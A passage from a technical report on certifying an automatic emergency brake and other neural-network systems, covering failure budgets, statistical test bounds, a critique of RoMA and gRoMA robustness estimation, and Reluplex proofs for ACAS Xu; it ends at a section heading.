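The brake is allowed to fail four times as often as the overall target when the lens is dirty, because dirty lenses are rare. The same reasoning would allow it to miss every wheelchair user, since in the earlier example those misses would use only a fifth of the failure budget. An authority that finds this unacceptable has to limit the failure rate for each group of people as well as the overall rate.

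The conditions in the table don't overlap, and together they cover every encounter. Levy and Perl use glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, which overlap because noise is always present. Their sum is still a valid upper limit if the tests for each condition include the others as often as they occur in use. If testers examine each condition on its own, they will miss combinations such as glare on a scratched lens, which may be worse than either alone.

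Failure probabilities add when any one failure is enough to cause harm and multiply when harm requires two failures together. The FAA gives the example of a catastrophe that requires both a hidden fault and the breakdown of a working part. If the hidden fault is present with probability 1/1,000 and the part breaks down 10⁻⁶ times per hour, the combined rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the part instead breaks down 10⁻⁵ times per hour, the probability of the hidden fault can be at most 1/10,000 to keep the same combined rate.

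As at Sizewell B, failure probabilities can be multiplied only if the failures are independent, and the FAA expects applicants to look for common causes before multiplying. A carmaker couldn't simply multiply the automatic brake's failure probability by the driver's, because low sun can dazzle the driver and the brake's camera at the same time.

### Choosing between proof and measurement

A proof needs a precisely stated property and a model of the component that engineers have reason to trust. A measurement needs a way to recognise failures and a population of cases that testers can sample as they occur in use. If a developer has all of these, it is often worth doing both. If neither is possible, the developer has to change the design or narrow the operating domain.

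The table applies these criteria to the brake and divides the target of 1 in 1,000 by cause of failure.

| Sub-claim | Written property and trusted model? | Population to sample? | Evidence | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The controller stops the car whenever the theorem's assumptions hold | Yes: a short formula and the laws of motion | Yes | Proof | 0 |
| The program in the car behaves like the proven controller | Yes | Yes, on a test bench | Both | 0.00005 |
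| Full braking begins within 0.3 seconds | For the software, but not for the mechanical parts | Yes, on a test track | Both | 0.00005 |
| The deceleration is at least 7 m/s² | No: it depends on tyres and road | Yes, on a range of roads | Measurement | 0.0001 |
| The distance estimate stays within 50 cm of the truth | No: nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels | Yes, in recorded encounters | Measurement | 0.0007 |
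| The encounter is one the theorem covers | No: it depends on what pedestrians and drivers do | Yes, in traffic records | Measurement | 0.0001 |

The controller's theorem receives no share because, if its proof is correct, the controller adds no failures of its own. The camera receives the largest share because its tests are the most expensive. By the formula for failure-free tests, a share of 0.0007 requires 4,279 encounters at 95% confidence, each with a pedestrian or a convincing dummy. The share of 0.0001 for deceleration requires 29,956 stops, but a test driver can make those on an empty road.

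The last row is probably the least realistic, because people step out from between parked cars at less than the trigger distance. If that happens in more than one encounter in 10,000, a better camera won't bring the system within the failure budget. The developer would have to prove a wider theorem, narrow the operating domain, or persuade the authority to exclude collisions that no brake could prevent.

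### Levy and Perl's two-stage proposal

In April 2026, Levy and Perl proposed a general procedure for certifying neural networks by measurement alone. They follow aviation and apply its failure target of 10⁻⁹ to an emergency brake.

In the first stage, an authority sets δ, the acceptable failure probability, and ε, the range of disturbances (such as sensor noise or changes of wording) within which the system must keep working. Levy and Perl compare choosing δ to setting a speed limit, which society does knowing that some accidents will still happen. They consider choosing δ a value judgement that engineers can't make alone, and want the authority to publish both quantities before any testing begins.

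In the second stage, the developer calculates an upper bound on the failure probability, and the system passes only if the bound is no higher than δ. The calculation needs no access to the network's weights, so an independent body can repeat it. The developer has to repeat it after every material update or change of operating domain. The certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the agreed range.

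The first stage would be an improvement whatever method follows it. Under the EU AI Act, providers choose their own thresholds, so a provider who has already seen the test results can choose one that the system meets. A public number fixed in advance would prevent that. As Levy and Perl acknowledge, no major jurisdiction has begun to set such numbers, and a badly chosen ε would produce a certificate for the wrong hazards. Whether the second stage can deliver the bound depends on two tools, RoMA and gRoMA.

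### How RoMA and gRoMA work

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, estimate how often small random changes to an input make a network give a confident wrong answer. Their method has five steps:

1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly and make many copies, each with random changes that alter no pixel by more than ε.
2. Run every copy through the network and record the highest confidence score that it gives to any wrong label.
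3. Use the Anderson–Darling test to check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
4. If they don't, apply the Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ, or with ln x when λ is zero. Software picks the λ that brings the scores closest to a bell curve. Then repeat the test, and stop without a result if the scores fail again.
5. Calculate the mean and standard deviation, and read from the normal curve the probability that a wrong label scores above a chosen threshold.

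In one example with 10,000 randomly changed copies of an image, the scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. The method gave a robustness of 95.9%, which means about 4% of random changes would cause a confident mistake.

Levy and Katz use the normal curve instead of direct counting because it requires fewer samples. Harmful changes are usually so rare that a tester would need an enormous number of copies to find any. With the curve, they can estimate the probability of an event that never occurred in the sample.

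In the certification proposal, δ is mainly the acceptable failure probability, but in RoMA it is the confidence threshold in step 5. Mistakes made with confidence below this threshold don't count as failures. Levy and Katz justify this by saying that a system should warn its operator when its confidence is low. That makes sense for a system whose operator can take over, but emergency braking leaves no time for an operator to respond.

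Levy and Katz tested RoMA on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Before the transformation, fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images gave normally distributed scores. With it, the method produced a result in 82% of the runs in one experiment and 90% in another. The remaining images would need another form of evidence. Robustness also varied between categories, with a random change leading to a confident mistake for 2.9% of cats but only 0.6% of trucks. They suggest that an authority could set a stricter limit for stop signs than for parking signs, and a limit of this kind would protect wheelchair users.

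RoMA examines one image at a time. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, extend it to a whole category by drawing a sample of images, running RoMA on those the network classifies correctly, and averaging the results. To limit the sampling error they use Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent values between 0 and 1, the probability that their average exceeds the true mean by t or more is at most

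e^(−2nt²).

They sampled 100 images per category and allowed an error of 5 percentage points. Average robustness ranged from 99.52% to 99.91%, and they reported that the chance of a larger error was below 0.16% in every category. But with n = 100 and t = 0.05, the formula gives a chance of 61%. They got the smaller figure by replacing the full range from 0 to 1 with a band of five standard deviations either side of the mean, assuming that robustness scores are normally distributed.

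The earlier results on the same photographs, though from a different network, make this assumption hard to accept. Aeroplanes had an average robustness of 99.1% with a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points. If the scores were normally distributed, more than 40% of them would be above 100%, which is impossible. Most images evidently score close to 100%, while a few score far lower, and a sample of 100 can easily miss them. Even if the margin were valid, an error of 5 percentage points would allow a failure rate 50 times the brake's target.

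### The comparison with exact counting

In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) checked RoMA against Exact Count, a formal method that divides the input region into smaller and smaller pieces until each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The volume of the unsafe pieces gives the exact failure probability. On six small artificial networks, RoMA's estimates were within about one percentage point of the exact values.

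These networks failed on between 10.6% and 95.4% of inputs, so the comparison tested RoMA in the middle of the distribution, where failures are common. For the most reliable of the six, RoMA underestimated the failure rate as 9.6% instead of 10.6%, an error on the unsafe side. That error of one percentage point is ten times the brake's entire target and ten million times 10⁻⁹.

RoMA's accuracy could not be checked on the networks closest to a real safety application, those of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, which have about 300 neurons each. Levy and Perl cite ACAS Xu as an example of the size at which exact counting is still possible, but in the experiment Exact Count ran out of time after 24 hours on all five ACAS Xu networks. RoMA took 10 to 15 minutes per network and gave robustness scores between 97.2% and 99.2%, but there are no exact values to compare them with.

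### The emergency-braking case

Levy and Perl illustrate their procedure with an emergency brake that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. They set δ at 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation and divide it among glare, scratches and sensor noise. The developer would then sample correctly classified images of pedestrians, run gRoMA, and certify the network if the resulting bound is at most 10⁻⁹.

Levy and Perl didn't carry this out. They specify no network, number of images or failure rate for their case, and they describe the exposure to glare and scratches only as high or low. They call the case a "structured proof-of-concept" and say that a full validation would require a real system. A case without data can't validate the method's statistical properties under industrially realistic conditions, though they also write that this one does.

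The units don't match either, because gRoMA produces a probability per altered image and the target is per hour. A camera that takes 20 frames per second produces 72,000 an hour. If an error in any of them could cause an accident, the union bound would limit the probability of error to about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ per frame. If only errors in frames that show a pedestrian matter, and the car encounters one pedestrian every 50 hours, for 40 frames, the limit is 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ per frame. These limits differ by a factor of 90,000, and the proposal doesn't specify which frames to count.

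### Whether the method can support its target

Levy and Perl note that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples 10⁻⁹ requires at 99% confidence, but they don't give the number. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to 0.01 and solving for n gives the middle column below. The last column gives the sample count for a plain test with no failures.

| Failure limit at 99% confidence | Samples for a Hoeffding margin of that size | Samples for a failure-free test |
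|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.3 million | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁹ |

At a million images per second, processing 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples would take about 73,000 years. Processing 4.6 billion would take little more than an hour, but someone would first have to collect that many independent images of pedestrians. Levy and Perl call the inequality "notoriously conservative" and suggest looking for more efficient methods. They worry that it will force developers to retrain or abandon networks that are safe enough. But at 10⁻⁹, no network could pass, however good it was.

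RoMA's apparent way around these numbers depends on a part of its normal curve that nobody has observed. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores is typically a little more than three standard deviations above the mean, whereas a probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to six. The Anderson–Darling test can compare the curve only with the scores in the sample. Suppose one random change in a million triggers a defect in the network, and all other scores follow the curve perfectly. A sample of 1,000 changed copies would have a 0.1% chance of triggering it. RoMA could then report a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ when the true figure is 10⁻⁶.

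Levy and Perl concede that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and lead to the certification of an unsafe system. They offer two fallbacks for scores that fail the normality test:

- The developer can narrow the range of disturbances until the scores become normal, and declare the rest uncertified.
- The developer can check every possible input, where there are few enough of them.

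The experiments by Levy and colleagues include an example of each, using two language models that judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores were normally distributed for 75% to 82% of sentences. With single-letter typing errors the scores weren't normally distributed, but they could check every possible error and found that RoMA's estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the exact values. When scores aren't normal, Levy and Perl suggest switching from typing errors to similar words. RoMA can handle that domain, but its results wouldn't cover the typing errors people will still make. Both fallbacks also apply only after the test has rejected normality, and the hidden defect in the example above would almost always pass the test.

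Both tools also start from inputs that the network already classifies correctly, which leaves a gap for every target, including modest ones. The network in the gRoMA experiment misclassified 6.3% of unaltered photographs, and none of these mistakes lowered its robustness score. A pedestrian detector with the same error rate could achieve perfect robustness and still exceed the brake's target by a factor of 63. To turn robustness into a failure probability, a developer has to add the error rate on unaltered inputs, which an ordinary test can measure. Levy and Perl don't include this gap among the limitations they discuss.

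The tools would need further work before they could be applied to the brake's camera, because they apply to networks that choose a label and the camera estimates a distance. Levy and colleagues mention networks that estimate quantities only as a future extension of gRoMA. RoMA could still help the developer of a pedestrian detector find which disturbances degrade it most. For the camera's share of the budget, though, counting failures in whole encounters is simpler and safer, because it doesn't assume a bell curve and it reveals ordinary errors as well as those caused by glare or a scratched lens.

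## Obtaining a confidence bound from tests

Counting failures in whole encounters takes little mathematics, but the count supports a confidence bound only if the testers set the rules before they see any results. A rule set afterwards can turn a failed test campaign into a successful one even if the brake has not changed.

### Planning and running the campaign

For the automatic brake, the procedure has six steps:

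1. Define the trial and the failure. A trial is one pedestrian encounter, and the brake fails if the car doesn't stop short of the pedestrian.
2. Describe the population and how to sample it. The population is every encounter in the operating domain, with the frequencies of the operational profile. Testers might draw roads, dates and times at random from traffic records and place a dummy where pedestrians cross.
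3. Choose the number of trials n, the permitted share of wrong bounds α, and the number of failures the brake may have and still pass.
4. Run all n trials on one frozen version of the system.
5. Score every trial by the written definition.
6. Compute the bound.

Failure must be defined with particular care. Self-driving cars tested on public roads usually carry an operator who is ready to take over, and Kalra and Paddock describe how developers work out afterwards whether the car would have crashed without the operator. A team that first discusses this question after an operator has braked will be inclined to decide that the car would have stopped in time. A cautious plan counts every such intervention as a failure, along with every encounter whose recording is lost.

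### When some trials fail

The formula used so far, (1 − p)ⁿ = α, applies only to a campaign without failures. If k of the n trials fail, the Clopper–Pearson method takes as its upper limit the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability α:

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summed over i from 0 to k.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. With k = 0, the sum reduces to the earlier formula. Statisticians call the limit exact because it is computed from the binomial distribution rather than from an approximation such as a bell curve.

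The table gives the number of trials that support a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. The last column shows how likely a good brake, which fails once in 5,000 encounters, is to pass each test.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that the good brake passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 55% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 75% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 87% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 93% |

Allowing one failure adds 1,747 trials, an increase of 58%. The extra trials may still be worthwhile, because a brake five times better than its target would fail the shortest test almost half the time. The tester has to choose the row before testing starts. If a campaign of 2,995 trials produces one failure, the formula gives a limit of only about 1 in 630.

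### Conformal prediction

A count of passes and failures does not record how large each error was. Conformal prediction uses the sizes of past errors to calculate a limit that a new error will stay below with a chosen probability. In the brake example, this limit could replace the 50 cm assumed so far for the camera margin e in the controller's formula.

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, give the standard method. The developer sorts N past errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

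⌈(N + 1)(1 − p)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up and p is the share of new errors that may exceed the limit. The method requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking, so it falls at or below the chosen position with a probability of at least 1 − p. Unlike RoMA, the method doesn't assume a bell curve.

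With p = 0.001 and 999 past errors, the formula selects position 999, which is the largest error. With fewer than 999 past errors, the required position is past the end of the list, so the method gives no limit.

Suppose the largest of the 999 errors was 46 cm, and the developer uses it as the limit. The probability that a new error stays below the limit is then at least 99.9%, averaged over all the sets of 999 encounters that the developer might have collected. But the developer has only one set, and the limit from that set may be too low. This happens if all 999 errors fall below the value that 99.9% of errors stay below, which has a probability of 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 37%. The developer can therefore be only about 63% confident that the limit from this set covers 99.9% of new errors.

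For 95% confidence, the developer needs 2,995 past errors. This equals the number of failure-free trials because the calculation is the same, with a failure defined as an error that exceeds the largest past error. The other rows of the table also apply, so a developer who uses the second-largest error as the limit needs 4,742 past errors. An authority should ask for this stronger guarantee because every car of the model would use the limit from a single calibration set.

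Each encounter supplies 40 related errors, one per frame. A common solution, which Geng and colleagues describe, is to calculate a separate limit for each time step and apply the union bound. Each frame could then use only a fortieth of the permitted share, which would require at least 39,999 past encounters. As with counting failures, treating the whole encounter as the unit and recording only its largest error requires fewer encounters. Geng and colleagues obtain tighter limits by letting them vary with the vehicle's state, which helps when the limits are used in a proof about its motion.

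### Testing hard conditions more often

Most encounters are easy, so most tests drawn from the operational profile D cover situations where failures are least likely. With importance sampling, testers draw situations from another distribution, Q, that favours difficult ones, and correct for this by giving each failure in situation x the weight D(x)/Q(x). The estimated failure probability is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests, n.

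The lens is dirty in 5% of the brake's encounters. If testers use a dirty lens in half of the trials, each failure with a dirty lens has a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and each failure with a clean lens has a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The weights correct for the oversampling of dirty lenses, so the estimate is correct on average.

Favouring difficult conditions can greatly reduce the number of simulator runs needed. Suppose the brake fails in one simulated encounter in a million. Testers who follow the profile need about 100 million runs to see 100 failures. If they instead favour glare and late appearances so strongly that one run in 100 fails, and each failure has a weight of about 1/10,000, they need only about 10,000 runs to see 100 failures and get the same estimate.

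Importance sampling works well for estimating a failure rate when the tests produce failures. When they produce none, it can make the bound worse. All of the brake's failures might occur in clean-lens encounters, which the testers sampled less often than the profile requires and which therefore have a weight of 1.9 each. In that case, 2,995 trials without a failure would support a bound no lower than 1.9 in 1,000.

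The bound improves if engineers can show separately that failures can't occur in the neglected conditions. Suppose one stop in ten takes place on a wet road, and engineers can show from tyre data that the car always reaches 7 m/s² on a dry one. If 2,995 wet stops all succeed, the failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000 on wet roads and 1 in 10,000 overall. Without the argument about dry roads, engineers would need the 29,956 stops calculated earlier to support the same overall bound.

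### Simulation and the road

A simulator can run more encounters than any test fleet, but the resulting bound applies to the simulator. To apply it to the road, the developer has to add a term for the gap between the two:

P(failure on the road) ≤ P(failure in simulation) + P(failure on the road where the simulation succeeds).

Suppose the brake completes 60 million simulated encounters without a failure. This limits the first term, the failure rate in simulation, to about 1 in 20 million with 95% confidence. To measure the second term, the gap between simulation and reality, the team has to reproduce real encounters in the simulator and compare the outcomes. If the brake succeeds in both the real and simulated versions of 2,995 encounters, the gap is at most 1 in 1,000, also with 95% confidence. The sum is then at most about 1 in 1,000, but with only 90% confidence guaranteed, because either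 limit could be wrong. The 2,995 real encounters alone would have supported the same limit with 95% confidence.

Simulation therefore can't lower the bound much unless engineers have other grounds to trust the simulator. Engineers often have such grounds for a reactor's protection software, because its inputs are a few measurements and they can run the compiled program on an emulator with realistic numbers. A simulator for the brake's camera is harder to trust because it has to reproduce glare, wet asphalt and how every kind of coat looks. Such a simulator is still useful for finding failures and for deciding which conditions to test on the road.

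### Correlated trials

The binomial formula assumes that encounters are independent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao describe why software failures may cluster. A system's inputs can drift into a region where the system fails and stay there for a while, or one failure can corrupt the software's internal state and cause the next. For the brake, low sun on a test route might blind the camera in every encounter of one afternoon, while a test campaign held under cloud would produce no failures.

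Salako and Zhao calculated how much a slight doubt about the independence of tests can raise the bound on a system's failure probability. They considered a system that can't be free of faults and has passed all of its 100,000 tests. Their method is Bayesian and assumes the worst about everything the assessor hasn't specified. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can claim, with 99% confidence, a failure probability of at most 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor allows a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated, the bound rises to 0.1. That is about 2,100 times higher, although Salako and Zhao describe the difference as four orders of magnitude.

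The limit rises so steeply because, in the worst case, a system either passes every test or fails every test. Such a system with a failure probability of 0.1 has a 90% chance of passing one test and the same chance of passing all of 100,000 tests. Few real test campaigns are this extreme. Salako and Zhao also cite Chen and Mills, who found that a small positive correlation between test results hardly changes the classical bound. Salako and Zhao's own result is best read as a warning that a very low limit can depend almost entirely on the belief that the tests are independent.

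The calculation also implies that, for a system that can't be perfect, a growing record without failures eventually lowers the assessor's confidence, because it becomes more and more likely that something is wrong with the tests. A few isolated failures can raise that confidence, since they rule out the possibility that all tests give the same result.

The practical remedy is to spread trials over many days, places and vehicles, and to count each group of possibly related trials as one trial. Suppose a team runs 50 encounters a day for 60 days without a failure. If all 3,000 encounters are independent, the upper limit on the failure probability per encounter is about 1 in 1,000. If the team assumes only that the days are independent, it has 60 trials, and the probability that a day contains a failure is at most 4.9%. This is also an upper limit on the failure probability per encounter, and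 the team can't claim a lower one without a further argument. Running one encounter a day on 2,995 days would avoid the problem but be far too expensive, so in practice a team would use many cars in many places at once.

### Unrepresentative samples and scoring errors

A sample can differ from the operational profile by including some situations too rarely or, worse, by omitting them. If 1% of real encounters involve a pedestrian with an umbrella and the testers never used one, the brake could fail in all of those encounters. The overall failure probability could then be about 1.1%, even with a limit of 0.1% for the situations they tested.

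If the tests include every kind of situation that occurs in use, testers can correct for differences in how often each kind occurs. If no kind is more than twice as common in use as in the tests, the failure probability in use is at most twice as high, so an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in 500. To find the ratio, testers need a record of the conditions in every trial and an independent source for the real frequencies, such as traffic and weather data. If the real frequencies are uncertain, testers should use the largest plausible ratio.

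Scoring errors weaken the bound in a similar way. A collision with a dummy is hard to overlook, but a person labelling recorded encounters may easily miss an error in the estimated distance. If labellers miss one failure in five, the true failure probability can be 1.25 times the calculated limit, so a limit of 1 in 1,000 has to be raised to 1 in 800.

To measure how often labellers miss failures, the team can mix known failures into the recordings without telling the labellers which ones they are. If the team plants 59 failures and the labellers find them all, their miss rate is at most 5%, at 95% confidence. This works only if the planted failures are as hard to spot as real ones.

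If the reference sensor that supplies the "true" distance can itself be wrong by up to 10 cm, the team should count every discrepancy above 40 cm as a failure. Any estimate that passes is then certain to be within 50 cm of the actual distance.

### Testing again until the system passes

Suppose a tester plans 2,995 trials, sees one failure and extends the test to 4,742 trials, as though one failure had been allowed from the start. A brake with exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in each encounter now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. If the tester is prepared to extend the test twice more, to 6,294 and then 7,752 trials, the probability is almost 11%. Each calculation is correct on its own, but the probability rises because the tester chose when to stop after seeing the results.

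The simplest remedy is to plan the extra look and split α evenly between the two looks. The brake passes after 3,688 trials with no failures, or after 5,570 with at most one. Each rule has a 2.5% chance of passing a brake that only just misses the target, so by the union bound the chance that either rule passes it is at most 5%.

Testers who want to check the results after every trial can use a running score. They first choose a failure rate they hope the brake achieves, for example 1 in 5,000. The score starts at 1. After each trial, they multiply it by the probability of the outcome at the hoped-for rate divided by its probability at the limit of 1 in 1,000. Each success therefore multiplies the score by 0.9998/0.999, which is about 1.0008, and each failure multiplies it by 0.0002/0.001, which is 0.2.

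The brake passes as soon as the score reaches 1/α, which is 20. If the brake's true failure probability is 1 in 1,000 or more, the score doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore stop at any time, for any reason. With no failures, the brake passes after 3,743 trials, 25% more than in the fixed plan, and each failure adds about 2,010 trials.

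The count of failure-free encounters restarts after any repair between campaigns, because a bad repair can make the system arbitrarily worse (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

A developer who keeps submitting new versions may eventually pass by luck, even if each version is tested on fresh encounters. If ten versions that should fail each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. An authority can limit this risk by allowing version j at most an α/(j(j + 1)) chance of passing wrongly. These chances add up to no more than α however many versions the developer submits. The first version then needs 3,688 failure-free encounters, the second 4,786 and the tenth 7,693. An authority could reasonably demand this modest increase, but it would have to know about every failed attempt.

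### Tuning on the test set

A developer can also use up a test set without repeating the official test. Suppose the developer trains 20 versions of the camera network, runs them all on the same 2,995 recorded encounters and submits one that made no mistakes. If every version fails in an average of 1.1 out of 1,000 encounters and their failures are unrelated, there is a 53% chance that at least one version makes no mistakes on the test set.

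The usual remedy is to select a version on one set of encounters and certify it on another that the developer has never seen. If new encounters are too expensive, the developer can divide α by 20, the number of candidates, as long as all of them existed before anyone looked at the results. Each version would then need 5,989 encounters without a failure, and the developer could submit any version that achieved this.

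Dividing α in this way doesn't help once engineers have studied the failures and retrained the network to avoid them, because its results on those encounters no longer indicate how it will perform on new ones. An independent body can prevent this by keeping the recordings to itself, reporting only a pass or a fail, and limiting the number of attempts.

### Very rare failures

Even a perfectly conducted campaign becomes impractical when the failure target is low enough. Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars that drive day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour:

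| What the tests should demonstrate at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| A rate lower than that of human drivers, if the cars are in fact 20% better | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

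The last row assumes that the tests need an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars were only 5% better than human drivers, detecting the difference in deaths would take 215 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the figures for injuries are far smaller, and a failure-free demonstration for injuries would be possible before release. Kalra and Paddock consider even these numbers optimistic, because they are calculated as if the human rate were known and fixed, when it is uncertain and changes over time.

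Aviation targets are even harder to confirm by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. At that rate, its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years.

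Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using a Bayesian argument. They found that an observer with no previous opinion about a system should expect an even chance of another 10⁹ failure-free hours only after it has already run for 10⁹ hours without failure. As a rule of thumb, such an observer should give a system that has not yet failed an even chance of running without failure for as long again.

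Developers can also record how quickly a program improves as they remove faults, and then extrapolate, but later improvements tend to take much more testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which removing faults had reduced one program's failure probability from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input. At the same rate of improvement, the program would reach the aviation target once 23 faults had been removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

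Accelerated testing changes these figures most for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that a tester who needs a tenth of a second per input would wait 1.14 million years for a failure if the system receives ten inputs a second in service, but only 16 days if it receives one a month. They expected little practical benefit, because a flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second, and systems that receive inputs less often usually need longer to process each one. Deciding whether each output is correct takes additional time.

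The automatic brake is much better suited to testing. A limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour allows it one failure in 20 million encounters, and demonstrating this at 95% confidence takes about 60 million encounters without a failure. Meeting that many on the road would take 3 billion hours of driving. But each encounter lasts only two seconds, so 1,000 computers could simulate all of them at normal speed in less than a day and a half.

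Computing power has therefore largely stopped being the obstacle. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that the self-driving company Waymo had by then driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion. The simulated distance is 36 times the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's failure-free case, while the real distance is about a fourteenth of that figure. Only the real miles count in full, because the simulator differs from the road by an unknown amount.

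In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reviewed their earlier paper and wrote that simulation had made very long test runs feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment and the scoring now limited what anyone could claim. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, yet also states that testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

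Littlewood and Strigini argue that the strongest credible claim about a system's failure rate depends on the system and on what evidence its design allows. A protection system of a few lines of code, for example, can support stronger claims than an air traffic control network. They therefore reject the fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand that other writers often attribute to them. Littlewood and Strigini advise engineers to plan for both statistical testing and formal proof while designing the system.

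## Obtaining a proof and listing its assumptions

A developer can prove properties of a neural network by itself, of the closed loop that a controller forms with the machine it controls, or of a simple guard around a component that nobody can prove correct. Each result is a theorem about a model. Before applying it to a car on a road, the developer has to list the conditions under which the road, the sensors and the computer match the model.

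### Proving a property of a network

Each neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up. Many networks then apply the ReLU function, max(0, z), which keeps the sum z if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative. Without this step the network would be linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, could be used to check its properties. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method to handle ReLUs.

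Their worked example has one input x and two neurons, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The output y is the sum of the two. Suppose a developer asks whether any x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at zero and repairs one broken condition at a time:

1. The output is too low, so raise it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the two neurons, so raise the first neuron's result to 0.5.
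3. That neuron now produces 0.5 from a sum of zero, which the ReLU function doesn't allow, so raise its sum to 0.5.
4. Its sum equals x, so x becomes 0.5. The second neuron's sum becomes −0.5 and its result stays at zero.

Every condition now holds, and x = 0.5 is an answer. To prove a property, the developer asks for an input that violates it. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the output must never exceed 1. If x is positive, the second neuron is off and the output is x. If x is negative, the first neuron is off and the output is −x. The output never exceeds 1 in either case, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

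A network with n neurons can have 2ⁿ combinations of "on" and "off" states. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by treating a neuron's two states as separate cases only after repairing the neuron's values five times.

Bound propagation takes a different route and calculates the range of each neuron from the ranges before it. In the example, each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so simple intervals give an output between 0 and 2. That is too loose to prove the property, because the intervals ignore the fact that both neurons depend on the same x. Sloping lines keep track of x. Between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is never above (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) is never above (1 − x)/2. Therefore

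y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1,

which proves the property without any case distinction. In larger networks the lines leave gaps, so tools divide the input range or split a neuron and calculate the bounds again.

### The standard case: ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 GB with 45 networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and takes five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. It scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

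| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proven for 41; no answer for 4 |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Violated by 35; proven for 1 |
| If the other aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proven for all |
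| The same, if it is moving away but more slowly than one's own aircraft | 42 | Proven for all |
| Four requirements for particular situations, such as a strong right turn when an aircraft approaches closely from the left | 1 each | Proven |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| With a large vertical separation and previous advice to turn weakly left, the advice is the same again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

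The two properties were violated for different reasons. In the last row, the counterexample confirmed a discrepancy with the lookup table that simulations had already revealed, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away, so the error was in the property.

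Katz and colleagues didn't claim that an aircraft following the advice avoids collisions. Proving that would require a model of how both aircraft move, which they suggested adding in later work. They also calculated with rounded numbers and stated that their safeguards against rounding errors didn't guarantee a correct result. The theorems also don't cover errors in the five input numbers.

### How large a network can be

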